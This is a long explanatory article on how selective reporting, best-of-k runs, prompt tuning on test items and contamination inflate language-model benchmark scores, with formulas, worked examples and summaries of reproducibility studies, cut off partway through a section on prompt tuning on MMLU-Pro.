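# How selective reporting and configuration search inflate AI evaluation scores, and what a rerun can reveal

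## What goes into a reported score, and what does a rerun repeat?

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do. Most evaluations of language models, which read and write text, consist of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. People also call this kind of test a benchmark, and its result is usually a percentage correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and governments use them to compare models and judge risks. One way to check a published score is to run the evaluation again.

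Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored 78% on a 500-question test, and an outside group repeats the test and gets 74%. The 20-question gap might be due to chance, to the outside group wording the instructions differently, or to the developer running the test several times and publishing the best result, and a reader cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

Real gaps can be wider. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their settings.

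### The parts of a score

An *item* is one question or task. The *configuration* is everything people choose besides the model and the items: the prompt (the instructions given with each item), the sampling settings, the tools, the limit on how much text the model may produce, and the code that marks the answers. A *run* is one pass through all the items under one configuration, and the *score* is the average mark. The *original score* is the first result published for a model on an evaluation, usually by its developer, and a *rerun* is a repetition of that evaluation by someone else. Some scores are calculated differently. Under pass@k, an item counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This is a good measure if it is labeled as pass@k, and it differs from making k whole runs and publishing the best one.

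Even on a multiple-choice test, the evaluator has many settings to choose. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looks at four software packages for running one such test, GPQA Diamond. Each words the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are) are 0, 0.5 and 1. For tasks that take many steps, the evaluator also chooses a *scaffold*, or harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%.

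Configurations also change between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's setup for SWE-bench Verified changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it enabled reasoning and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7, it averaged 5 trials at maximum reasoning effort. These models' scores therefore come from slightly different tests, even when a chart shows them side by side under one benchmark's name.

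It helps to write the score as a sum:

score = true performance + configuration effect + item-sampling noise + run noise

True performance is the average score the model would reach over all items of the kind being tested, across reasonable configurations. The configuration effect is how much a particular setup raises or lowers that average. Item-sampling noise comes from which items happen to be in the test, since another 500 questions might have been a little easier. Run noise comes from the model itself, which may answer the same item correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove run noise, because how a provider batches requests can still change the output.

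For the noise there is a standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. With a share p correct out of N items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

SE = √(p(1−p)/N)

A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. People usually describe this as the error from sampling items, and for a model that always answers the same item the same way, it is exactly that. If the answers vary, the formula already takes in run noise as well. Miller splits the variance, the square of the standard error, like this:

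Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / N

Here x is the model's chance of success on an item, and σ² is the variance of a single answer's score around that chance. In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Run noise, the second term, therefore makes up two thirds of the total variance. Having the model answer every item K times and averaging the scores divides the run noise by K and leaves Var(x) unchanged. In this example, four answers per item halve the total variance, and averaging more answers can remove at most two thirds of it.

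The split between run noise and item-sampling noise matters for reruns because item-sampling noise cancels out when two runs on the same items are compared. If the questions happen to be easy, they are easy for both runs. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only run noise matters for a claim about one specific set of questions, but that a claim about general ability is also subject to noise from sampling the questions. Wang also finds that models' success rates on individual items fit a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, under which run noise accounts for half the variance of a single run.

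If p is 76%, midway between the 78% and the 74%, the gap between two single runs on the same 500 items has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The four-point gap is then about 2.1 standard errors, just past the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the outside group used 500 new items, the standard error rises to about 2.7 points and the same gap is only 1.5 standard errors, which is quite ordinary. These figures rely on an approximation and assume that nobody picked either score for being high.

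More items do not help with the configuration effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out the variance of a score that averages over N items, V configurations and K answers to each item. Leaving out the interaction terms, it is

Var(score) ≈ σ²(items)/N + σ²(configurations)/V + σ²(runs)/(N·V·K)

Nearly every published score uses a single configuration, so V is 1 and the middle term keeps its full size however long the test is. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the test grew, because they narrowed around a score that the configuration had shifted.

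The size of that term seems to depend heavily on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing tried four prompt wordings and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%; wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark for which Messing used other language models as graders, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8%. *Brittlebench* (2026), by Angelika Romanou and colleagues, tested models on prompts that were rephrased or otherwise altered without changing their meaning. According to Messing, it attributed close to half of the variance in performance to such changes. That share is an upper bound, because the team ran each version of each item only once and could not separate prompt effects from run noise. It also describes individual answers, before the effects of wording average out, so it does not contradict the small MMLU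 figure.

A difference in scores between two configurations does not by itself show that the configuration caused it. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 items, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied over a similar range.

### How a score comes to sit too high

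Noise alone doesn't inflate scores on average, because it lowers them as often as it raises them. Inflation arises when someone looks at several scores and picks the highest. That score reflects good luck as well as any real advantage of the setup, and the luck won't repeat. *Selection inflation*, also known as the winner's curse, is the amount by which a score is expected to exceed its true value because someone picked it for being high.

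Developers can end up with an inflated score in four ways. They can run the same evaluation k times and publish only the highest result (best-of-k reporting), which inflates the score more when the test is noisier or k is larger. They can try many prompts or settings on the test items and publish the best score on those same items (test-set tuning). They can enter many private variants of a model in a ranking and reveal only the one that did best. Messing notes that Singh and colleagues documented this practice on a working leaderboard in 2025. Finally, the model's training data may have included the test items or close copies of them (contamination), which is the complaint in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Unlike the other three, contamination requires no selection, and it raises the model's score on every run.

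All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) lists 41 design decisions that can lead to a false conclusion, some of which researchers make actively and others passively. For example, an engineer who expects a score of about 78% and gets 71% looks for a bug, fixes the one she finds and runs the test again. If the first run had given 80%, she probably would not have looked. Even if every repair she makes is correct, her published scores will still be biased upward.

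### What the number is supposed to measure

Whether 78% is too high depends on the quantity it is supposed to estimate, and there are at least three candidates.

A score can estimate the average result of a fixed setup, with the same model, prompt and settings, over many runs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two versions of this average. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because comparing generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions the test includes.

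Another candidate is the best result a skilled user could get. A government worried about misuse wants to know this, since a capable attacker will not stop at the default prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute looks for that result using better prompts, tools such as a command line, several answers to choose from, and scaffolds. This work is called *elicitation*. The institute cites research that equates the gains with those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training, so an evaluator who skips elicitation may badly underestimate a model.

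The third candidate is how well a whole tuning procedure performs on new tasks. A company that plans to have a program search for prompts and then use the winner on its own work needs to know how well the winner will do there. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses this question by studying eleven open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) under two kinds of automatic tuning. It warns that the winner's score on reused benchmark items can overstate how the full procedure performs on fresh data.

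A little notation shows how these fit together. Let θ(c) be the true average score under configuration c, over all items of the kind, and let S(c) be the noisy score on the actual test. Somebody tries a list of configurations and picks ĉ, the one with the highest S. Then, on average over repetitions of the whole exercise,

S(ĉ) ≥ the highest θ(c) on the list ≥ θ(ĉ)

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest of several noisy numbers is, on average, at least as high as the highest of the true values behind them, and the right-hand one because noise sometimes makes the search pick the wrong configuration. So the winner's score on the data used to choose it tends to overstate the true scores of both the best configuration tried and the one picked.

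Searching for a better configuration is legitimate. It usually finds one, and the skilled-user question requires it. The bias comes from reporting the winner's score on the same data used to choose it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report on another. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The inequality covers only the configurations on the list, and a user with more time or skill might find a better one. So 78% can overstate how well the chosen setup performs and still understate the best the model can do.

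### What a rerun repeats

The word "rerun" is similarly ambiguous. The outside group might use the same items and configuration, which comes closest to repeating the measurement. It might keep the items but change the configuration, for instance by replacing the developer's scaffold with a standard one. Or it might write new items of the same kind, which neither the developer nor the model has seen. Each kind of rerun reveals different causes of a gap. For example, an exact repeat can reveal a lucky run but not contamination, because a contaminated model will do just as well on the leaked questions the second time.

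Machine learning researchers have terms for these distinctions but use them inconsistently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and tried to standardize the terms. They use *reproducibility* to mean that a different team gets the results with the original code and data, *replicability* to mean that a different team gets them with different code or data, and *adaptability* to mean that the original code gives similar results on new data. Only 4% of the papers dealt mainly with adaptability, the category closest to a rerun on fresh items.

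The kind of rerun that is possible depends on what the developer shares. Gundersen and colleagues sort reproducibility studies by whether the original team released only a written description or also shared code, data, or both. They also separate getting the same outcome from reaching the same conclusion. If a developer reports 78% and a rerun gets 74%, the outcome differs, but the rerun still supports the conclusion that the model beats a rival at 60%. In their strict sense, the same outcome means the same answer on every item. Checking this requires the original answers, which only 4% of AI studies had shared, according to a 2018 survey they cite. Without those answers, an outside group can compare only total scores.

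Independent evaluators do much of this work, and government institutes do some too. Epoch AI, for example, has compared developers' own GPQA scores with results from its own runs, using one model per developer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists third-party evaluators among its main intended readers, along with developers and organisations that deploy models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets developers cannot access, which gives it a standing supply of fresh items. Regulators also have an interest, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, and a rerun is the obvious way to check that.

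Outside groups usually know the developer's published score when they run their own tests, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with that score and investigate large discrepancies, since a faulty connection to the model can lower a result. This is sensible, and Epoch AI describes doing much the same when it tests open models through outside providers. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the scores agree is also selecting, in favor of the original score, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. A log of every attempt, including the discarded ones, lets readers judge how much weaker.

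## How much does reporting the best of several runs inflate a score?

Best-of-k reporting means running the same model k times on the same items with the same configuration and publishing the highest score. That score exceeds the model's average only by luck, and the expected excess can be calculated from k and the run-to-run noise.

### The expected best of k runs

Treat each run as an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here σ is the run noise in the whole score, in percentage points. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a single run lands below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The best of k runs lands below that point only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(z)^k. The slope of this function is the density of the best score, and averaging z over that density gives

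expected best score = μ + c(k) × σ, where c(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

and φ is the density of a single run. For two runs, the integral comes to 1/√π, or about 0.56. The table gives c(k) for other numbers of runs, with the resulting inflation on a test with 1.6 points of run noise and on one with 6.5. The next subsection explains where those two figures come from.

| Runs (k) | c(k) | Inflation if σ = 1.6 | Inflation if σ = 6.5 |
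|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 16.2 |

The inflation grows slowly with k because very lucky runs are rare. About one run in 6 lands more than one standard deviation above the mean, one in 44 lands more than two above it, and one in 741 more than three. Going from one run to two adds 0.56σ, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26σ. A developer who makes five runs gets about half the inflation of one who makes 50.

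Suppose an engineer makes a second run only when the first scores lower than she expected, and publishes the better of the two. If her expectation equals the true mean, on average she makes 1.5 runs and inflates the score by 0.48σ, most of the inflation she would get by always making two runs.

Reporting a confidence interval doesn't correct this inflation. A 95% interval that reflects run noise contains the true mean 95% of the time if the developer made one run, but only 78% of the time if it is centered on the best of ten runs, and 28% if it is centered on the best of 50.

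Comparisons are biased when developers make different numbers of runs. If two models are equally good and each developer publishes the best of ten runs, the inflation cancels out on average. If one developer publishes the best of ten and the other makes only one run, the first will report the higher score ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest.

### Where the noise comes from

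Consider a 30-item test on which a model always solves 10 items, never solves 5, and solves the other 15 half the time. Its average score is (10 + 7.5)/30, or 58%. Only the 15 uncertain items vary between runs, and they behave like coin flips, so the number solved has a standard deviation of √(15 × ½ × ½), or 1.94 items. That is 6.5 points. The best of eight runs adds 1.42 times this, about 9 points, and the developer publishes 67% for a model that averages 58%. (An exact calculation with coin flips instead of the bell curve gives 9.1 points rather than 9.2, so the approximation works well even on a test this small.)

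A 500-item test with the same proportions has 250 uncertain items. The standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and the best of eight runs adds 2.3 points. Noise between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the inflation takes four times as many items. The inflation is also smaller when the model answers more consistently. If only 3 of the 30 items in the smaller test were uncertain, the best of eight runs would add about 4 points.

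Item-sampling noise doesn't contribute, because all eight runs share the same items. More generally, if any two runs have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

expected best score = μ + c(k) × σ(total) × √(1−ρ)

where σ(total) includes the noise that the runs share. In the 30-item example, the usual standard error formula gives 9.0 points, which covers both kinds of noise. Multiplying that by 1.42 would suggest an inflation of 12.8 points, well above the true 9. If the runs were identical, ρ would be 1 and there would be nothing to gain from repeating them.

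The share of a score's variance that comes from run noise differs between tests. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it for 16 models on 99 recent coding problems, with two prompts and five runs each. For the median model, repeating runs could reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1.34, so run noise made up about a quarter of a single run's variance. Wang's model of success rates, described in the previous section, puts the share at half. With a share of one quarter, √(1−ρ) is 0.5, so best-of-k reporting inflates a score by half as much as its full standard error would suggest. Zhou and Wen's figure comes from one benchmark at one temperature, and even there the factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models.

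### Run noise in multi-step tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding evaluation. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation, a developer who published the best of ten runs would gain about 2.3 points, which is as large as the improvements developers often claim for new models.

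Their data also allow a rough check of the formula. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its best run scored 26.4%, which beat the average by 2.5 points, while the formula predicts 2.2. With the other scaffold, the best run of DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model with extra training for coding, beat its average by 1.0 point, while the formula predicts 1.5. The scores passed a standard test of normality in 11 of the 12 combinations, but with ten runs the test can detect only a large departure from the bell curve.

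At temperature zero, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold was higher, at 1.2 points instead of 0.7. When a task takes many steps, a trivial difference near the start can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues traced how this happened in two temperature-zero runs on a task that involved changing Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens (pieces of words) were identical. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. This led to different search commands and then different edits, and only the second run put the new code in the right place.

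Smaller tests can vary much more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well models use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation comes from the grading, because a language model marks the answers and writes new marking criteria each time. But if the 95 tasks succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation could not exceed √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The observed figure might be higher by chance, or something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool outage.

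The formula c(k) × σ, which assumes a bell curve, overstates the inflation when scores have a long lower tail, because unusually bad runs increase the standard deviation without raising the best score. In the LiveMCPBench scores, the best of 23 runs was 7.4 points above the mean, while the formula predicts about 10. The worst run was 11.5 points below the mean.

Some scoring methods make the noise look larger still. *When Elo Lies* (2026) rated models on programming contests with Elo, the chess rating system. Over three runs on the same problems, MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832, 1503 and 1483, so its best run was 226 points above its average. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. A typical figure for run noise on a test can therefore be badly wrong for a particular model. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeated reasoning tests 30 times, the spreads of different models' scores overlapped so much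 that comparing one run of each could reverse their ranking.

### Small mathematics tests

Researchers often use competition mathematics to test reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Some of these tests are very short. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 points on AMC'23.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A standard deviation on 30 independent items cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the figure of 15 is probably the spread between the highest and lowest runs. In their final comparison, where they ran each model ten times on AIME'24, most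 standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points and the largest is 8.9. Even the lower figures are large, and the 6.5 points in the 30-item example are realistic.

One small model's AIME'24 score, averaged over seeds, also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters with different hardware. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its more likely words, moved them by up to 8. A developer who searches through the settings can therefore choose from a wider range of scores than repeated runs with fixed settings would give.

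Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated a range of published models with the same software and hardware, using the best settings they found for each one. The creators of several models had started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows some of the averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

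| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The reported gains for the OpenRS models were 10 to 15%, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement over the starting model. II-Thought and FastCuRL did somewhat better on AIME'24, but Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that these gains did not carry over significantly to AIME'25. Of the models built from this starting point, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. By the formula, a developer who ran the unmodified starting model ten times on AIME'24 and published the best run would report about 36%, nearly the same as DeepScaleR's true average.

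The original claims didn't necessarily come from picking lucky runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the OpenRS evaluation as using 32 answers per problem. If its score was the average of those, run noise would be only about one point, far too little to explain the missing gain. Differences in settings or in how the creators tested the starting model seem more likely explanations, but the re-evaluation doesn't show which is right.

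Some claims held up. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains for several models that started from Qwen2.5-Math, which had not been trained to follow instructions. One of them, Oat-Zero, scored 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. MATH500 has 500 items, and its scores vary much less between runs. Training on worked examples from stronger models also held up well. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

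Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These calculations assume run noise of 1.5 points and a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement.

### Choosing among training seeds

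All the noise so far comes from testing a finished model more than once. Training also involves random choices, so two models trained in the same way can differ in quality. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured this while teaching open models to reason in Greek. They trained one model three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training data. On a 1,000-item test, the three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

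The scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this training variation as roughly twice the test's item-sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. Such figures are usually 95% margins. If this one is, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation from training is closer to 2.5 times that.

With only three runs, though, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the result covers one model and one training recipe. The scores also look more like two normal runs and one failure than a bell curve. In the low-scoring version, 41% of the answers lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. If most runs land near 76% and a few score far lower, training many more versions and picking the best would not raise the score much further. Both researchers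 work at the company that made the models, but they had little reason to exaggerate this finding, since it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

Picking the best training run has a different effect from picking the best evaluation run. If a developer trains five models and releases the best one, users get the model that earned the score. Rerunning the evaluation will reproduce that model's lead, except for the part that came from luck in the evaluation. But the score overstates how well the training method usually works, because another team that uses the same method will, on average, get an average model. Detecting this would require repeating the training, since a rerun only tests the released model.

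### Best run, majority vote and pass@k

Evaluators have good reasons to attempt each item more than once, but the resulting scores are easy to confuse. The next table shows scores from four common methods on the 30-item example, with eight attempts per item.

| Method | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight runs | 58% | The model's usual performance |
| Best whole run | 67% | The luckiest of eight runs |
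| Majority vote on each item | 58–82% | A system that answers eight times and votes |
| pass@8 | 83% | The share of items solved at least once in eight attempts |

The average of several runs is an unbiased estimate of the usual score and is more precise than a single run. Averaging eight runs reduces the run-to-run noise from 6.5 points to 2.3.

Publishing the best whole run as the model's score is the biased method, and a user couldn't select a run this way. Someone with 30 new problems can run the model eight times, but can't tell which run was best without the answers.

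In a majority vote, the evaluator takes the most common of the eight answers to each item. This needs no answer key, so a user can do the same at eight times the cost. The benefit depends on how much the wrong answers vary. On the 15 uncertain items, the model is right half the time. If its wrong answers to an item are all different, the correct answer nearly always wins the vote, and the score rises to about 82%. If they are all the same, the correct answer wins only half the time, and the score stays at 58%. A majority-vote score is a fair result, but for a different system from the model answering once, so it should be labeled with the number of votes. Otherwise readers may compare it with another model's single-answer score.

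Pass@k, unlike a majority vote, requires the answer key. If c of m attempts at an item succeeded, the usual estimate for that item is

1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the m, all failed. The evaluator then averages the result over the items.

This estimate is unbiased, but the quantity it estimates can be far from the usual score. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt, and its pass@5 was 52.9%. By the formula, the best of five whole runs would have scored only about 36%. Pass@5 is much higher because it takes the best attempt on each task separately, so the lucky attempts don't have to fall in the same run. The model solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts,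 a measure called pass^5.

Pass@k is useful when the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can generate five solutions and keep one that passes. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't check the answers that way, so pass@5 is a poor guide to how good an answer they will get.

Selection can still inflate any of these scores. If a developer repeats an entire majority-vote evaluation ten times and publishes the best result, the score is inflated in the usual way, but σ is now the run-to-run noise of the voting system.

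### How reinforcement learning research dealt with the problem

The problem is older than today's language models. In the 2010s, many researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs to play video games or control simulated robots. Training was expensive and the results varied a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task with identical settings. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), as if the groups had used different algorithms.

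Henderson and colleagues also noted that it was not uncommon for papers to select the top few runs from a larger number, and cited two examples. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did the group's own paper.

Four years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed how selection had changed published comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games. The creators of one algorithm, CURL, had evaluated it ten times during training and reported the highest score. Scored the same way, an older algorithm, DER, did far better than CURL's published result. When both were scored by the standard method, the evidence strongly favoured DER, reversing the published ranking.

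The reported results for SUNRISE, another algorithm, used whichever of eight settings scored best on each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues repeated this procedure on DER with a dummy setting that had no effect, so any gain could only come from selecting lucky runs. The gain accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage over DER.

Some researchers had defended reporting the best of N runs because a real user might train an algorithm N times and keep the best result. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training N times and keeping the best result is itself a different algorithm. It is legitimate to study, but its result is also random, and the best of N runs is only one measurement of it. A fair evaluation would repeat the whole procedure several times.

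Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report such results openly. Researchers usually train a model with many different settings and choose the best on validation data, which are items they set aside for this purpose. Dodge and colleagues suggest that they publish a curve showing the expected best validation score for every number of attempts n. If the settings are random draws, the results that researchers already have are enough to estimate it:

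expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum is over the observed scores v, and P is the share of observed scores at or below v, or strictly below it. The reasoning is the same as for c(k), but with the actual scores in place of the bell curve.

The number of settings researchers try can change which model looks better. On a test of classifying sentences by sentiment, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had a higher expected score than a neural network when researchers tried fewer than about 10 settings. With more attempts, the neural network had the higher expected score. Readers can't see this when a paper reports only the best result for each model and omits the number of attempts.

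*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that Dodge and colleagues' formula for the expected best score is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low. Suppose a researcher has two scores, 70% and 80%, and wants the expected best of two attempts. The formula in effect draws twice from the observed scores and can draw the 70% both times, so it gives 77.5%, even though the better of the two actual attempts scored 80%. The paper's unbiased alternative estimates the expected best of n attempts by averaging the maximum over sets of n different runs. This avoids the bias as long as the researcher has made at least n runs and reports them all.

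## What happens when prompts and settings are tuned on the test questions?

Publishing the best of ten runs of one configuration raises the score only through luck. Trying ten different configurations can also turn up a better one, so the highest score usually includes some real improvement. An outside group that repeats the evaluation needs to know how much of the gain is real and how much applies only to the test questions.

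### How much of the gain is real

An engineer who tunes on the test might write 20 prompts, score the model with each one on all the test items, keep the prompt with the highest score, and publish that score.

Suppose the true scores of the prompts vary around an average μ with variance A, and the noise that differs from prompt to prompt has variance B. If both follow bell curves, the best of k prompts will on average score

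μ + c(k) × √(A + B)

where c(k) is the multiplier from the previous section. A share A/(A+B) of the gain over the average prompt carries over to new items. The rest, B/(A+B), is fitted to this particular test.

The table applies this to 20 prompts that average 70% and whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It assumes that half of the usual error variance cancels because all the prompts are tested on the same items.

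| Items in the test | Gain over the average prompt | Part that carries over | Part fitted to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

The smallest test shows the largest gain from tuning, but the smallest share of that gain carries over to new questions. With 100 items, the engineer mostly picks a prompt that scored well by luck, whereas with 5,000 she picks a good prompt and reports its score almost correctly.

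Some of the inflation from tuning on the test questions is run noise, which disappears when anyone runs the winning prompt again. The rest arises because the prompt suits these particular questions. For example, an instruction to convert all units first will help on a test with many unit conversions. An exact rerun keeps that advantage because it uses the same prompt and questions. At temperature zero, multiple-choice questions usually produce little run noise, so an exact rerun will reproduce nearly the whole inflated score, and new questions are needed to reveal the inflation.

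### When one developer searches harder than another

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* separates the winning configuration from the tune-then-deploy procedure that found it, and defines the procedure's performance exactly. If a company ran the whole search again on a new sample of items, with the same budget B, and then used whichever configuration came out, its expected score would be

θ(B) = E[ μ(W, â(B; D)) ]

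Here D is the sample of items used for tuning, â(B; D) is the configuration the search returns, W is a new item, and μ is the model's average score on that item with that configuration. The expectation E averages over tuning samples, random choices in the search, and new items.

The researchers used a simulated 500-item test to measure how far the winning configuration's score can exceed its true score. They compared two systems whose configurations all had the same true score of about 60%. The first system's developer tried between 3 and 50 configurations, the second system's developer always tried 3, and each published their highest score.

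| Configurations tried for the first system | Inflation of its score | How often it came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

The win rates follow the same counting rule as for repeated runs. A developer who tries 50 of the 53 configurations should win 50/53 of the time, or 94%.

Both systems answered the same questions here. In a second version, each system got its own questions, and the developer who searched more won from 71% of the time (20 configurations against 5) to 88% (100 against 5). The advantage is smaller because one system may draw easier questions, which adds noise unrelated to the search.

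Error bars don't correct for this inflation either. In a related simulation with 50 equally good configurations, the usual 95% interval around the top score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was too high.

By design, nothing in these simulations could be improved, so the whole gain was luck. Real prompts differ in quality, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured on real models.

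### Tuning prompts on MMLU-Pro

The researchers then tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU. They used two automatic tuners: random search and DSPy, software that generates and tests instructions and worked examples. Each tuner had 100 training questions and a budget of 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Random search produced a shortlist of ten prompts, and DSPy produced six. The researchers scored each shortlist on a separate pool of test questions, 1,251 of them for Math. The test questions therefore influenced only the final choice among six or ten prompts, which is a mild form of test-set tuning.

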